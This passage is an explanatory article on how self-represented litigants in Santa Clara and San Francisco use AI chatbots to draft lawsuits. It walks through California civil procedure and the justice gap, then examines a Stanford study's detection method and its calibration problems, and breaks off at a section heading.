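# Self-represented litigants and AI-drafted lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco courts, 2026

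## How does a person sue in a California court without a lawyer?

A self-represented litigant, also called "pro se" or "in pro per" in American courts, is a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer. In California, such a person can start a civil lawsuit by writing a document called a complaint, filing it and paying a fee. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford University researchers reported in November 2026 that more than a third of the complaints they examined from that year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI drafting. A chatbot's effect on someone suing alone depends on what the court requires of them and who else would have helped.

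### The court and the complaint

Each of California's 58 counties has a superior court, a trial court that hears almost every case that starts in the state system, including criminal charges, divorces and contract disputes. The type of civil case depends on the amount of money at stake. According to Riverside County Superior Court, an individual can bring a claim of up to $12,500 in small claims court, where the parties fill in a short form and generally speak for themselves. Larger claims are "limited" civil cases up to $35,000 and "unlimited" cases above that. In both limited and unlimited cases, the plaintiff (the person suing) needs a complaint.

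According to LegalMatch's *How to File a Civil Lawsuit in California?*, a complaint must set out a cause of action and demand a remedy. A cause of action is a legal ground for suing, such as breach of contract. Each one has elements, which are the facts the plaintiff must allege and later prove. For breach of contract, these are roughly that a contract existed, that the plaintiff kept to it or had an excuse, that the defendant broke it, and that the plaintiff lost something as a result. A complaint that leaves out an element is legally incomplete, even if it describes unfair treatment in a moving way.

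A plaintiff can write a complaint in two ways. The first is to fill in a form complaint, a template with boxes and blanks that the state's courts publish for the two most common types of case. According to Orange County Superior Court's *Filing a Lawsuit*, one form covers contracts, fraud and "common counts" (stock claims for money owed), and the other covers personal injury, property damage and wrongful death. If neither form fits the dispute, the plaintiff must research the law and type a complaint from scratch on pleading paper, which has 28 numbered lines per page, as Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Filing a Complaint to Start a Civil Lawsuit in California* describes. A chatbot can help most with a complaint written from scratch, because a form already supplies much of the legal structure and leaves limited room for prose.

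### One dispute, from filing to judgment

An imaginary tenant moves out of a rented house in San Jose, and her landlord, a small company, keeps her $6,000 deposit without explanation. California law gives a landlord 21 days to return a deposit or account for what it has kept. If she wants only the $6,000, she belongs in small claims court, and most people in her position would be wise to go there. But if the landlord kept the deposit in bad faith, the same law lets a judge award her up to twice the deposit in addition to the deposit itself. Her claim could then be worth as much as $18,000, which is too much for small claims unless she gives up the amount over the limit. A tenant who has never heard of the penalty won't know she has this choice, so a lawyer's knowledge matters even before she starts writing her claim.

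If she sues for the full amount, she can use the contract form, since a lease is a contract, but the penalty comes from a statute and she would have to add that claim in her own words. She files a summons and a civil case cover sheet with the complaint. California Courts' *Fill out forms to sue someone* tells plaintiffs to identify the proper business entity on the summons when there are several. She needs to be careful here because a landlord's letters may carry the name of a property manager who never held the deposit.

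The clerk then collects a filing fee of $225 to $450. Courts must waive the fee for anyone whose household income is at or below 200% of the federal poverty guidelines. The Judicial Council of California (2026), the policymaking body for the state's courts, updates this threshold every year.

The tenant must then have the papers formally delivered to the defendant, a step called service. She cannot deliver them herself. She can pay a process server or the sheriff's office to do it, or ask a friend who has no part in the case, according to the Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Steps in a Lawsuit*.

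The landlord generally has 30 days after service to respond. If it does nothing, the tenant can ask for a default, a decision made without the landlord's side. If it files an answer, it denies some or all of what she wrote and lists its defenses, such as that she left a hole in the wall. Or its lawyer may file a demurrer, a request to throw out a complaint as legally insufficient. On a demurrer, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they are enough to support a legal claim. So a tenant whose complaint is entirely accurate can still lose at this stage because she forgot to say that she paid the deposit. Judges usually let a plaintiff fix such a gap and file again. If she fights the demurrer instead, she has to write a legal argument, normally with citations to statutes and earlier cases, which is probably the hardest early step in a lawsuit for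 a person without training.

A person who sues without a lawyer cannot count on the judge to make up for not having one. Sacramento Superior Court warns people who represent themselves to expect "the same, but no greater, consideration" as other litigants and attorneys receive.

If the court allows the complaint to proceed, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. This is usually the longest part of a case, according to California Courts' *Steps to sue someone*, and many disputes settle along the way. A lawyer would know which documents to demand and what a fair settlement offer looks like. If the two sides don't settle, the case goes to trial and the judge enters a judgment. The whole process can take a year or more. A tenant who neglects her case may lose and have to pay the landlord's costs. If she wins, she still has to collect the money herself.

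### Why people go without a lawyer

People who can't afford a lawyer have a right to a free one if they are charged with a crime, but not in most civil cases, even when they could lose their home or custody of a child, according to the State Bar of California. Legal aid organizations offer free lawyers, but since 2022 the income limit has been 200% of the federal poverty level. Many households below that limit also go without a lawyer. In 2019, in its first study of the problem, the State Bar concluded that the state's legal services could not meet the need.

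This shortfall is called the justice gap, the difference between people's civil legal needs and the legal help they receive. The State Bar of California's *2024 justice gap study shows growing unmet legal needs* summarizes the latest figures for California, which come from a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 residents. Nearly three-quarters of households had at least one civil legal problem in the previous year, compared with 55% in 2019. People got no legal help, or not enough, for 85% of their problems. The share of households with a problem ranged only from 72% to 75% across income groups.

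Cost is only part of why people go without a lawyer. People sought legal help for 18% of their problems, down from 32% in 2019, and most did not know that a lawyer could help with many everyday civil problems. But cost matters a good deal for those who do ask. When Californians took a problem to a lawyer, one time in five the lawyer told them the case was valid but not financially worth taking. The imaginary tenant could easily get that reply, since legal fees in a contested case over $18,000 may use up much of that sum. Respondents said they would pay $153 on average for an hour's consultation. Only 24% of the state's $57.8 billion legal market serves individuals.

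Figures on how many people go to court without a lawyer are much weaker. The usual one is that three-quarters of American civil cases involve at least one party without a lawyer. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) gives this figure, as does *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which takes it from a 2015 report by the National Center for State Courts. That report covered more than 900,000 cases in ten counties across the country, and NCCRC's *3/4 of civil cases have one unrepresented party* (2015) dates the underlying data to 2012–2013. The figure counts cases in which either side lacked a lawyer, and the party without one was usually the defendant. It is therefore weak evidence of how many people start lawsuits on their own, the group that matters most for AI-drafted complaints.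 California Courts' *Programs for Self-Represented Litigants* reports an "ever-increasing number" of people without counsel but gives no figure.

### Why debt collection is a separate group

Much of that imbalance comes from debt collection suits, which companies file in bulk, through lawyers, against individuals who almost never have one. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid accounts from the original lender and try to collect on them. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of 2025 debt cases in the four states with available data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

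Johnson Raba (2023), in *One-Sided Litigation*, examined 2.2 million California court records from 2009 to 2020. Debt claims averaged a quarter of the civil docket over the period and reached 37% in 2019 across the 16 counties she studied. Between 95% and 99% of defendants had no lawyer, fewer than one in ten took any part in the case, and the creditor won a judgment in 57% of cases. Collectors file suits over even very small debts in regular civil court because they use lawyers, whom small claims court generally excludes. Debt claims may make up a larger share of the docket now. In San Diego, creditors filed more than 32,000 collection suits in 2025, compared with 18,784 civil suits of all other kinds, according to LexisNexis' *San Diego Superior Court Sees Major Surge in Collection Lawsuits*.

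When one side doesn't respond, only the court checks the other side's papers, and it has little time. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment in these cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt-buyer cases that had ended in default judgments and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded the creditor less.

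Debt suits are therefore a poor guide to how ordinary people draft complaints. A few high-volume filers produce a large part of them, so a change in one company's template or software could alone change a county's figures. In these suits, the person without a lawyer is the one being sued. Leaving them out, as the Stanford researchers did for their headline figure, gives a better view of people like the tenant.

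### The help that courts already offered

California has done more than most states for people without lawyers. Self-help centers have been a core function of its courts under a court rule since January 2008, according to ATJ Library's *State Profile*. In 2018 the state nearly tripled their funding, to $30 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As more people go without a lawyer, courts offer self-help services* (2019). Attorneys run the centers, which are free to people of any income. An online guide with more than 4,000 pages is also available and gets over 7 million visits a year.

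The opening list of services on Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Self-Help Center/Family Law Facilitator's Office* page covers family law, restraining orders, guardianship, conservatorship, name changes and landlord-tenant cases. It does not include general civil suits, and staff do not help with any area the center has not specifically listed. The landlord-tenant help is for evictions, so it does not cover a suit over a deposit. As of April 2026, the center offered remote help three days a week, from morning to early afternoon, and in-person help at the courthouse only for emergencies. The court's *Do-It-Yourself Resources* (2026) flyer refers other litigants to the county law library, a small claims advisor and lawyer referral services, some of which offer a cheap half-hour consultation.

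San Francisco's equivalent is the ACCESS Center. The San Francisco Superior Court (2025) lists small claims, residential evictions and family matters among the center's subjects, but not general civil suits. In-person visitors sign in for one of a limited number of tickets. In neighboring Alameda County, the Superior Court's *Self-Help Services* page states explicitly that the court's center does not assist with general civil cases.

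Even where a center covers the subject, its staff give information, not advice. They can explain what a form is for, but they can't tell a tenant whether to claim the penalty or how to answer a demurrer, because they serve both sides, including landlords without lawyers. Conversations with them are not confidential. For help with a civil complaint written from scratch rather than on a form, a person who could not pay a lawyer had legal aid if they qualified and could get it, perhaps a free clinic, and otherwise a library.

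### How a chatbot turns a story into a complaint

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and then tune to follow instructions. The tenant types in what happened, including the dates, the deposit and the landlord's failure to respond, and asks for a complaint for Santa Clara County Superior Court. Complaints follow a fairly fixed pattern, and the training text includes a great deal of legal writing, so the model can generate, piece by piece, a document that looks like a complaint, with the names of the parties, numbered paragraphs of fact, a heading for each cause of action, and a list of what she wants at the end. It may well include the deposit statute and the penalty, which she had never heard of. If her account leaves something out, the chatbot may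 respond with a question about it, or it may fill the gap with something plausible that never happened. She can print, sign and file the result without any lawyer having read it.

The same process produces invented citations, which lawyers call hallucinated citations. A citation to a court decision has a rigid format, with two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page and a year. A model can produce a string that fits the format and suits the argument whether or not the case exists, because generating text doesn't require looking anything up. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, said that people mistake chatbots for "a lookup engine for American English". He was talking about a judge's use of them, but litigants make the same mistake.

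Connecting the model to real sources reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which systems that selected supporting passages before writing made fewer unsupported claims than systems that wrote and cited at the same time. But Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that even AI tools built for legal research have proved more fallible than their makers acknowledged.

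A complaint seldom needs to cite cases. It states facts and names the legal grounds, perhaps with a statute or two, so a chatbot can draft a whole complaint without inventing a case. The tenant faces a greater risk after the demurrer, when she asks the same chatbot for a legal argument and it cites cases. If she files those citations without checking them and the cases don't exist, the judge may penalize her.

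## What did the Stanford researchers find in the two counties?

*Detection Objection* (2026), a paper co-written by Daniel Ho and published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its RegLab, estimates what share of complaints collected from four state courts, including those of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, showed signs of AI drafting. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's November 19, 2026 announcement, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED reports a share above a third for both counties.

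The researchers say their study is the first to attempt this in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases. Earlier studies looked at federal courts, where a dispute like the tenant's over her deposit would almost never appear. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the first recommendation in one of those federal studies was to repeat the work on state court data.

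### What "more than a third" counts

The researchers could not watch people write, so they compared complaints with two sets of filings whose origin they could be fairly sure of. The filings in one set contained hallucinated citations, so somebody must have used AI, and those in the other predated ChatGPT. The percentages are estimates of the share of complaints that look more like the first set than the second.

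A flagged complaint has prose that resembles the filings with hallucinated citations, but it doesn't necessarily contain fake citations and may not cite any cases. If the tenant's chatbot wrote her an accurate complaint with the correct deposit statute, it could still be flagged.

The estimates depend heavily on calibration. With different settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, though Stanford HAI describes the published estimates as conservative. The upward trend is easier to trust than the exact percentages, because a detector that wrongly flagged a constant share of human writing would raise every year's figure without producing a steep climb. The near-zero estimate for 2022 was expected, since ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year and the researchers used filings from before its release as their standard of human writing.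 A much higher estimate for 2022 would mainly have shown that the method was faulty.

The figure also covers only the complaints the researchers examined, not all the lawsuits in the two counties. Since they announced the results in November, the 2026 figure can't cover the full year. And because the figure excludes debt collection, the share of all civil complaints could be much lower. Suppose a county receives 1,000 civil complaints and 370 of them are debt suits, in line with Johnson Raba's figure for 2019. If 36% of the other 630 are flagged and none of the debt suits are, that makes about 227 complaints, or 23% of the civil docket. This isn't an estimate for Santa Clara or San Francisco, but it shows how a clerk could see AI drafting in well under a third of incoming complaints even if the researchers are right.

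Federal figures are lower. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Southern California found AI-generated text in about one in five complaints. People may use AI much more in California's state courts than in federal ones, but the difference could also come from how it was measured. The Stanford team calibrated its estimates with its own method, and a change of settings alone can move a result by far more than the gap between a fifth and a third.

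### The split in Santa Clara

In Santa Clara County, the share of complaints by self-represented litigants that showed signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Among complaints filed by attorneys in the county, the share in 2026 was about one-third. Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) gives the same rise from 19% to 72%.

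That is a very fast change for people who mostly don't know each other and have no employer telling them which software to use. It coincided with a rise in weekly users of the main consumer AI tool, from roughly 150 million in fiscal year 2024 to 490 million in fiscal year 2025, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services.

The share could have risen this much in two ways. People who would have sued anyway may have started writing with a chatbot, or chatbots may have drawn in people who would not otherwise have sued. For the second explanation to account for the whole increase, self-represented complaints would have had to nearly triple in two years. Suppose there were 100 such complaints in 2024, of which 19 were flagged and 81 were not. If nobody in this group changed their habits and all the newcomers used AI, the total would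 have to reach about 289 for the 81 unflagged complaints to make up 28% of it.

Nothing on that scale has happened in the federal courts, where the self-represented share of non-prisoner civil cases rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million cases. Santa Clara could be different, but unless its self-represented filings grew enormously, a large part of the rise must come from people who would have written their complaint some other way a few years ago. Focal News reports Ho's impression that many of them now use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library.

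The gap between self-represented litigants and lawyers is harder to interpret than the rise. Legal writing repeats a lot of boilerplate, which gives a detector less distinctive text to analyze. A lawyer who pastes AI-drafted paragraphs into a firm's old template and edits them also probably leaves fewer traces than someone who prints a chatbot's output unchanged. The true difference in use may therefore be smaller than 72% versus a third, but those figures are so far apart that it is very unlikely to be zero.

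None of this can be assumed to hold in San Francisco, because the 72% figure is for Santa Clara. Both counties have an overall share above a third, but the split between self-represented litigants and lawyers may differ, since quite different mixes of people and habits can produce much the same total. For example, if self-represented litigants filed 30% of a county's complaints, and 60% of their complaints and 25% of lawyers' complaints were flagged, the overall share would be 35.5%.

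### Who files most of the flagged complaints?

A self-represented litigant's complaint in Santa Clara was more than twice as likely as a lawyer's to be flagged. Whether self-represented litigants filed most of the flagged complaints also depends on how many complaints each group filed.

Let *s* be the share of all examined complaints that come from self-represented litigants, and treat "about one-third" as 33%. Then flagged complaints by self-represented litigants make up 0.72*s* of the total, and flagged complaints by lawyers make up 0.33(1 − *s*). The self-represented group is ahead only if

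0.72*s* > 0.33(1 − *s*), which means *s* > 0.33 / 1.05, or about 31%.

At that point, flagged complaints from each group make up about 22.6% of all complaints, so the overall flagged share is about 45%. The table illustrates the result for several values of *s*, using the two published rates rather than a count of actual complaints.

| Self-represented share of all complaints | Overall flagged share | Self-represented share of flagged complaints |
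|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 10% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% |
| 17% | 40% | 31% |
| 31% | 45% | 50% |
| 40% | 49% | 59% |

The 17% row is roughly the federal level. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025 had at least one self-represented party. If Santa Clara had the same share, self-represented litigants would file 168 of every 1,000 complaints, and 121 of those would be flagged. Lawyers would file the other 832, and 275 of those would be flagged. Lawyers would account for more than two-thirds of the flagged complaints, even though their complaints would be flagged at less than half the rate of those from self-represented litigants.

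The federal figure is at best a rough comparison. It is too high for this purpose because it includes cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer. Removing debt suits from the Santa Clara sample also raises its self-represented share, because lawyers filed a large number of those suits.

The overall share is a better clue. The researchers described it as "more than a third", and they would probably have written "nearly half" if they had found 45%. If the true figure is between 34% and 40%, the table implies that self-represented litigants filed well under half of the flagged complaints, perhaps a third or less. The inference has a weakness, because "about one-third" for lawyers could mean 30% or 36%. Self-represented litigants would have filed most of the flagged complaints if the overall share was above about 42% in the first case, or 48% in the second. But even 42% would be an odd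 figure to describe as "more than a third".

So lawyers probably filed most of the flagged complaints in Santa Clara. If a court's rules on AI drafting covered only people without lawyers, they would likely miss most AI-drafted complaints. AI drafting has become the normal way for self-represented litigants to write a complaint, while it still appears to be a minority practice among lawyers, based on the detector's results.

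### What the researchers did not measure

The study is about how complaints were written, and several things that readers will want to know lie outside it.

The study does not measure whether the claims have merit, so a strong case and a hopeless one count the same if their prose looks the same. Focal News quotes Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who took no part in the study, making the same point about the quality of the documents.

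The researchers also did not follow the cases to their outcomes. That would have been hard to do for the lawsuits from 2026, since many were probably still waiting for an answer or a ruling on a demurrer when the paper came out.

The researchers also did not measure income. Poverty is only one of the reasons people go without a lawyer, so the 72% does not measure how many poor people use AI to get into court. A researcher might get a partial answer by checking whether flagged complaints come with fee waivers more or less often than others.

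The percentages are shares of documents, so they also don't show how much of each complaint AI wrote. The tenant might ask a chatbot for the entire complaint and sign it unread. Or she might write five pages herself and ask it only to tidy the language, so that the facts, the claims and the decision to ask for the penalty would all be hers. Widespread light editing and less common wholesale drafting could produce similar percentages, but they would have quite different implications for whether the people who signed the complaints understand them.

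AI could draft 72% of self-represented complaints in a year whether the total number of complaints rose, fell or stayed flat. Determining whether courts now receive more lawsuits because of AI requires counts of filings over time.

### How KQED and the authors presented the finding

KQED's headline was "AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers". The second half is right if "especially" refers to rates. The first half slightly overstates the evidence, because "drafting" suggests that AI produced the document, whereas the researchers describe signs of AI-assisted drafting. The article's text uses their more careful wording, but it opens with hallucinated citations in California court filings and goes straight on to the figure of more than a third, so a hurried reader could think that a third of complaints contain made-up cases.

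Stanford HAI's title has a similar problem, since "flooding" is a claim about volume, although the title includes "might" and its second half says that proof is another matter. The announcement says that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm courts and delay justice for vulnerable people, but it gives this risk as a reason to measure AI use, not as a finding.

The Stanford researchers concluded that AI in the law is "a question of how, not whether". This seems a fair description of Santa Clara in 2026, where most complaints by self-represented litigants and about a third of those by lawyers show signs of AI, too many for a court to treat as occasional irregularities. Ho told reporters that some judges wish nobody would use AI, but that this is no longer realistic. According to Focal News, the researchers see both benefits and risks for a state that already has an access-to-justice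 crisis.

They also expect detection to get harder as developers train language models to mimic human text and style. If a repeat of the study in 2028 flags a smaller share of complaints in Santa Clara, people may have stopped drafting them with AI, but the drop could just as well be due to newer models no longer leaving the same traces.

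## How can anyone tell that a complaint was drafted with AI?

Nobody can tell for certain from the text of one complaint, unless it contains something like a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Estimating how many complaints in a large group had AI help is easier, because researchers can measure how often their software errs on filings of known origin and then correct the total. The Stanford percentages for Santa Clara and San Francisco are estimates of this kind. Most of the serious doubts about them concern the filings of known origin, which limit how accurate the estimates can be.

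### How a detector scores a text

An AI detector is software that scores how closely a passage resembles machine-generated writing. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a study of AI writing in mathematics papers, describes two ways to build one.

One way is to measure how predictable the wording is. At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A passage made up mostly of high-probability words is scored as more likely to be AI-written, since a chatbot would probably have chosen similar words. Madigan and Burrell (2026), two researchers at Visa, call the assumption behind this method the likelihood hypothesis.

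Complaints are hard for such a detector to judge. California lawyers have long written "Plaintiff is informed and believes, and thereon alleges", and after the first few words of that phrase the rest is almost certain, whether a person or an AI is writing. Madigan and Burrell also found that most of these detectors average their scores over words in very different contexts, which can wipe out a signal that is strong in some of them. This seems likely to happen in a document that mixes a tenant's own story with stock phrases.

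The other way is to train a classifier. Developers collect many texts that they know or assume people wrote, and many that they had AI models write, then adjust a program until it separates the two. Pangram, a commercial detector, and EditLens, which anyone can download, both work this way. Pangram labels a text as human, AI or something in between, and EditLens estimates how heavily AI has edited it.

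Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-generated. The usual method is to run the detector on texts known to be human-written and pick a score that very few of them exceed. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used about 80,000 human documents and set the threshold so that 1% of them would be flagged by mistake, which is the false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

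The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary prose. Pangram's developers report that its latest version, Pangram 4, detects more than 99% of AI text with a false positive rate of 0.004%. Rajendhran and colleagues compared it with their own detectors and found that it had an average detection rate of 97.3% and an average false positive rate of 0.3% across 19 sets of test documents. Chicago Booth describes an audit of three commercial detectors in which all had false positive rates below 1%, but Pangram missed 2% to 4% of AI texts and Originality.ai missed 10% to 40%, depending on which model had written them.

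Tests like these work because the testers know where each text came from, which people outside the laboratory usually don't. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of college applications, found very few false positives with Pangram and another detector, GPTZero. It could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because there was no record of which applicants had used AI. Anyone who studies court filings has the same problem.

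### Why legal prose defeats them

Stanford HAI gives several reasons why these good results don't carry over to court papers. Lawyers repeat boilerplate and use a narrower vocabulary than people use in general writing. The developers of commercial detectors may also not have included legal writing in their training data, which would leave the software with no examples of human-written complaints. The researchers found that Pangram and EditLens either failed to pick out AI-assisted filings or needed extensive tuning first.

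A mathematical proof, like a legal complaint, is a formal kind of writing that leaves its author few choices. Huang and colleagues had AI models write replacements for human-written passages from mathematics papers. On text extracted from PDFs, Pangram 4 detected 69% of the replacement prose by the most advanced models and 32% of the replacement proofs. One version of EditLens detected about a quarter of the prose and none of the proofs.

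The researchers then reset Pangram's threshold using human-written passages from the same field. With the same software and test passages, the detection rate rose to 87% for prose and 66% for proofs. So much of the problem was that a score that meant "probably human" in general writing didn't mean the same in mathematics. Even after the reset, Pangram missed about a third of the proofs, and a recalibrated detector would presumably miss some AI-assisted complaints too.

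This helps to explain why different settings gave results from 10% to 98% for the same Santa Clara complaints. The person running a detector makes several choices that can move the result:

- The threshold probably matters most. If the scores of most complaints lie close together, a small change in the threshold can move nearly all of them from one side to the other.
- Texts with an in-between label have to count as AI or as human. Huang and colleagues counted them as AI, and the admissions study found that doing so raises the false positive rate somewhat.
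- Versions of the same product differ. On the original source files of the mathematics papers, Pangram 3.3.2 detected 13% of AI-written proofs and Pangram 4 detected 36%.
- Court papers usually come as PDFs, and some are scans, so the researcher must first turn page images into text. In the mathematics study, using character recognition instead of direct extraction lowered Pangram 4's detection rate on proofs from 32% to 25%.

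Neither end of the range is a believable estimate. A setting that flags 98% of complaints would almost certainly also flag most complaints filed before ChatGPT. But a researcher who tried only one setting and had no old filings to check it against could have published any figure between the two ends.

### From a flagged rate to a true share

There is a standard way to correct for a detector's errors, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The detector flags some AI-assisted complaints correctly and some human ones by mistake, so

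flagged rate = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Rearranging gives the prevalence formula:

true share = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

The general method is to correct the share of complaints flagged as AI-assisted for the detector's errors, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a detector flags 35% of complaints, detects 90% of the AI-assisted ones and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. The true share is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 35%, because the wrong flags roughly balance the misses. If the false positive rate is 20% instead, the true share is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 21%.

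So the same 35% could mean a third of complaints or a fifth, and the only way to know which is to measure the detector's errors on legal documents. Measuring them also shows when a setting is useless. Suppose a detector flags 98% of new complaints, 99% of AI-assisted ones and 96% of human ones. The formula then estimates that 67% of the new complaints are AI-assisted. If the rate for human complaints is actually 97%, the estimate falls to 50%. A one-point error in the false positive rate moves the estimate by 17 points because the detector barely separates the two groups.

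### PhantomDocket and ScoreMix

Human legal writing is easy to find, since nobody drafted a complaint with ChatGPT before its release. Filings known to involve AI are much harder to find, because most people don't disclose it. Outside the courts, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller did admit it. In August 2026 Pangram flagged his *Wall Street Journal* op-ed as entirely AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI".

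Huang and colleagues solved this problem by generating their own AI texts. A legal researcher could likewise ask several chatbots for a thousand complaints, but these would lack the changes real litigants make to a draft, such as adding their own facts, cutting paragraphs or pasting in an old letter to the landlord.

The Stanford researchers used hallucinated citations instead. Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has kept a database of cases in which judges accused someone of relying on fictitious citations or admonished them for it. According to Focal News, the Stanford team used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations. They combined material from the database with a control set of filings and named the resulting benchmark PhantomDocket.

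Good controls resemble the known AI filings in everything except the use of AI, because a detector can otherwise separate the two groups by some other difference. For example, if all the filings with fake citations were briefs and all the human ones were complaints, the scores might differ only because briefs contain more argument.

ScoreMix, the team's calibration method, then estimates what share of new filings resembles the known AI group more than it resembles filings from before ChatGPT. The name suggests a mixture estimate, a standard technique that extends the prevalence formula from a single threshold to the whole range of scores. In its general form, it treats the scores of new complaints as a blend of the two known groups:

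*n*(*s*) = *p* × *a*(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *h*(*s*)

Here *n*(*s*) is the share of new complaints with score *s*, *a*(*s*) is the share of known AI filings with that score, and *h*(*s*) is the share of known human filings with it. The researcher chooses the AI-assisted share, *p*, that makes the two sides match as closely as possible. An invented example with three bands of scores shows how this works.

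| Detector's score | Known AI filings | Known human filings | New complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 37% |
| High | 50% | 5% | 23% |

A researcher who flags only the high scores would report 23%, and one who also flags the middle scores would report 60%. A mix of 40% AI filings and 60% human ones reproduces all three figures in the last column. In the first row, for example, 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40%. The prevalence formula also puts the AI share at 40% with either threshold. Calibration can therefore produce the same estimate from two different flagged rates, as long as the known groups represent the new complaints.

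The idea of estimating the share of AI-modified text in a whole body of writing predates the Stanford paper. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a 2024 method that finds the share that would make the observed wording most probable. It estimated that 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences just after ChatGPT's release was AI-modified. PhantomDocket adds a set of real legal filings for which a judge, in effect, supplied the evidence of AI use.

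### Are filings with fake citations typical?

People who file hallucinated citations didn't check them, so they probably didn't edit the rest of the draft much. A careful user might rewrite half the paragraphs and look up every statute. If careful users' complaints score lower, the detector will miss some of them. Suppose 60% of complaints are AI-assisted, but most of the people who filed them edited heavily, so the detector flags only half of those complaints. With 5% false positives, it flags 32% of all complaints. A researcher who assumes a 90% detection rate, because that was the rate on the careless filings, would estimate the true share at 32% instead of 60%.

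The age of the models has a similar effect. Fake citations have accumulated over several years and come from many chatbots, whereas an AI-drafted complaint from autumn 2026 probably comes from a recent one. Newer models can be harder to detect. In the mathematics study, one version of EditLens detected just over half of the prose from a set of open-source models but a quarter of the prose from the most advanced ones. Both problems support the Stanford researchers' view that their estimates are conservative.

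Other problems could push the estimate up. A fake citation proves that AI had some part in a filing, but the litigant may have asked a chatbot only for cases and written the argument herself. The filing would still count as known AI. If a tenth of the known AI filings were like this, the detector would seem to catch less AI writing than it does, the formula would overcorrect, and a true share of 35% would come out as about 39%. This error is probably modest, since someone who trusts a chatbot to find cases is likely to let it write too.

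A more troublesome difference is that complaints seldom cite cases, while a filing has to cite them to get into Charlotin's database, so the known AI filings must include many briefs and motions. A chatbot may write legal argument in a different style from an account of a missing deposit. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result. A good check would be to test a few hundred complaints from people who had told researchers, in confidence, how they wrote them.

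Self-represented litigants accounted for more than half of the database's American cases in late 2025, and lawyers for most of the rest, according to Cronkite News (2025).

### Could the detector be confusing amateurs with machines?

People without lawyers write differently from lawyers. They may explain too much, copy phrases from websites or use a formal tone that they think a court expects. Chatbots do some of the same things. If the detector misclassifies this style as AI, the 72% figure for self-represented litigants in Santa Clara could be too high.

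The near-zero estimate for 2022 covers all complaints together, so it could hide a high error rate for self-represented litigants. If they wrote one in ten of the complaints, and the detector wrongly flagged 20% of theirs and none of the lawyers', the mistakes would be only 2% of the total. Whether the 2022 complaints can rule out this problem depends on how many of them self-represented litigants wrote.

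The rise within the group is much better evidence. The figure for self-represented litigants was 19% in 2024. Make the most hostile assumption, that none of them used AI that year and every flag was a mistake. If the detector still wrongly flagged 19% of human complaints in 2026, the true share *p* would have to satisfy

*p* + 0.19 × (1 − *p*) = 0.72,

which gives about 65%. That already assumes the detector misses no AI-assisted complaints, and if it misses some, the true share is higher. An amateur style that stayed the same for two years could therefore account for only a small part of the 72%.

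People could also have changed how they write. Those who read a lot of chatbot prose may pick up its phrases, and so may people who never open a chatbot but use AI-written sample complaints from a self-help website. But for this to explain most of the rise, about half of self-represented litigants would have had to change how they write within two years without using AI. It is much more plausible that they used it.

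Changing templates are a bigger worry for the lawyers' figure. A firm that files hundreds of similar suits a year may revise its standard complaint once with a chatbot's help, then reuse it with new names and dates. Every copy could be flagged, although AI drafted only one document. A new template that a human wrote could also shift the scores if it read more like the known AI filings. Excluding debt collection cases removes the most obvious bulk filers, but not all. A researcher could test for this effect by grouping near-identical complaints and counting each group once. Templates should matter less for self-represented litigants because they rarely file in bulk.

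### Second languages and translation

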